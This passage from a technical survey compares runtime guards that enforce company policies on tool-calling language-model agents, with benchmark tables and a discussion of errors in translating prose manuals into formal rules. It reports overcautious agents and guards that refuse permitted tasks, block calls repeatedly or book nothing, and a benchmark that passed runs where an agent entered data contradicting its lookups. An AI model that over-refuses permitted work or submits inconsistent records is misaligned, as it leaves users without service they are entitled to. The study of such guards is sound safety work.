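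In September 2026, Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, in seven customer service domains. The policy permitted some tasks and forbade others.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 91% | 32% | – |
| Policy in the instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
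| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

When the policy was in the instructions, the agent became too cautious as constraints were added, completing 87% of permitted tasks with one or two constraints and 18% with ten or more. ContrAgent's completion rate stayed at 77% or above. With a weaker model, putting the policy in the instructions blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. But the weaker model completed fewer permitted tasks, because a supervisor doesn't make the model better at doing them.

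### Advice after a refusal

In the healthcare domain, ContrAgent reduced the share of permitted tasks completed from 90% to 83%, because the agent did not try again after a refusal. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems with other guards. In one task, a user wanted a business-class flight that the company's travel manual did not allow. AgentSpec, a guard with fixed rules, blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs but did not suggest economy class, and in five runs the agent booked nothing. DynaGuard, which uses a language model as a judge, blocked 50 calls in a row during another task.

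MENTOR attaches advice to its refusals. Suppose the manual requires the agent to check the distance before booking a trip, forbids flights under 500 km, and allows business class only if the trip is urgent and economy is full. A user asks for a business-class flight from Toronto to Chicago:

1. The agent tries to book a train. MENTOR blocks the call, quotes the rule about distance and suggests the exact call that checks it.
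2. The agent checks the distance, which is 700 km, so it may book a flight.
3. The agent tries to book business class. MENTOR blocks the call because nobody has said the trip is urgent. An SMT solver looks for permitted arguments, and MENTOR suggests the same booking in economy.
4. The agent books economy. The duty to book a trip is now fulfilled, so MENTOR allows the agent to finish.

MENTOR works out this advice by translating the temporal rules into a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment chooses their results. At each point, it marks calls that would make a violation unavoidable and calls that would advance an open duty. It prevents the agent from finishing while a duty is open, up to a limit on the number of calls. With access to a model's word probabilities, MENTOR can also rule out unsafe calls while the model is writing and make useful ones more likely. This helped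 Llama 3.1, a small model that often repeated blocked calls despite the written advice.

The table gives the percentage of tasks on which all five runs passed the benchmark's compliance check in October 2026, with advice given as text. The manuals also state what the agent must get done, so an agent cannot pass by doing nothing.

| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini alone | GPT-5.4 mini with MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | Claude Haiku 4.5 with MENTOR |
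|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62 | 77 | 64 | 72 |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49 | 63 | 58 | 72 |
| Retail | 21 | 40 | 23 | 26 |
| Airline | 34 | 61 | 55 | 64 |

Part of the improvement is greater consistency. In the airline domain, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in an average of 67% of runs both with and without the MENTOR shield, but with the shield its successes were concentrated in fewer tasks.

Anand and colleagues also found that a benchmark can miss violations if it does not check the data in a tool call. In one hospital task, the agent had to look up a patient's insurance status and use the result to register the patient. The simulated registration tool returned the correct answer whatever the agent entered. In 68% of an unguarded Qwen3 model's runs that the benchmark counted as successful, the model had entered information that did not match the lookups.

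### How translation from prose can go wrong

Earlier shields worked from rules that were already formal. Agent-C, ContrAgent and MENTOR can use rules that a language model has translated from prose. If the translation is wrong, the guard will enforce it as strictly as a correct one.

A common mistake is to leave out what a rule applies to. "No flights under 500 km" concerns a particular route. If the formula omits the route, the rule will forbid every later flight once one short distance is recorded, such as Toronto to Montreal. It is just as easy to confuse an attempt with a success. A duty to book a trip should require a confirmed booking, because otherwise a failed attempt would fulfil it.

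Combining rules that look correct can change their meaning. Suppose a policy requires an agent to check the stock and then ask a manager before giving a refund. A developer might write two rules, "ask a manager before a refund" and "check the stock before asking a manager". Together, these also prevent the agent from asking a manager about anything else until it has checked the stock. Kamath and colleagues warn about this effect and provide a separate operator, Seq, that requires calls to occur in a given order. Its drawback is that it requires those calls to occur in every session.

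A translation may also omit rules. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded runs that had broken a policy, and their contracts detected 75.1% of them. Correcting every error in the most important test, which checks whether the forbidden action succeeded, raised the detection rate only to 75.4%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining misses to gaps in the contracts.

Developers have several ways to find such mistakes. In ContrAgent, a language model fills in formula templates and translates the completed formulas back into English for a person to review. The software also checks whether all the contracts can be satisfied together and, if not, looks for the smallest sets that conflict. This check finds contradictions but cannot detect a missing rule.

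MENTOR uses a loop of three language model agents. One translates the manual into formal rules, and another invents sample runs and labels each as compliant or not. A conventional program compares the labels with the results of applying the rules. The translator can revise a rule or contest a label, and the third agent settles disputes by referring to the manual. The process stops when the rules and labels agree or after a fixed number of rounds. Agreement doesn't prove that the translation is right, because the agents may misread the same sentence in the same way.

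The translator's quality matters a great deal. A Qwen3 agent passed all three runs on 64% of the operations tasks with rules written by Claude Opus 5, compared with 34% with rules written by a Claude Sonnet model. In a separate test by Kamath and colleagues, rules that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for Agent-C gave the same compliance and task completion as handwritten ones, but that test covered only one model and one set of shop tasks.

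While the agent runs, MENTOR uses a language model, called the labeler, to turn the user's request and any prose results into facts that the rules can use. The guard is only as reliable as those facts, much like the gates with fallible judges that Ray analysed. A Qwen3 agent passed all three runs on 80% of the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks with GPT-4.1 as the labeler, but on only 2% with Llama 3.1, far below its score without a shield.

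### Rules without a model of the environment

Suppose a language model steers the delivery robot by calling a "move" tool, and the only rule is that the robot must never enter B. In the version where C slopes, Agent-C would allow a move from A to C because the robot might then go on to D, which complies with the rule. ContrAgent would also allow it, because progression leaves G ¬b unchanged at C. A shield with a model of the floor would block the move because C is outside the winning region.

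MENTOR comes closer to such a shield because it solves a game and can block a call that makes a later violation unavoidable. But it builds the game from the translated manual, which describes the company's rules but not everything its tools might do. If the manual doesn't mention the slope, the game has no move for a slide from C into B.

The same gap affects office work. If every refund must be followed by a confirmation email, a guard may allow a refund just before the email service fails. Computing a winning region would require a model of how the email service can fail, and other tasks would also require models of databases and customers. Without such a model, a developer can still reduce the risk by requiring the email before the refund, as in Ray's payment example.
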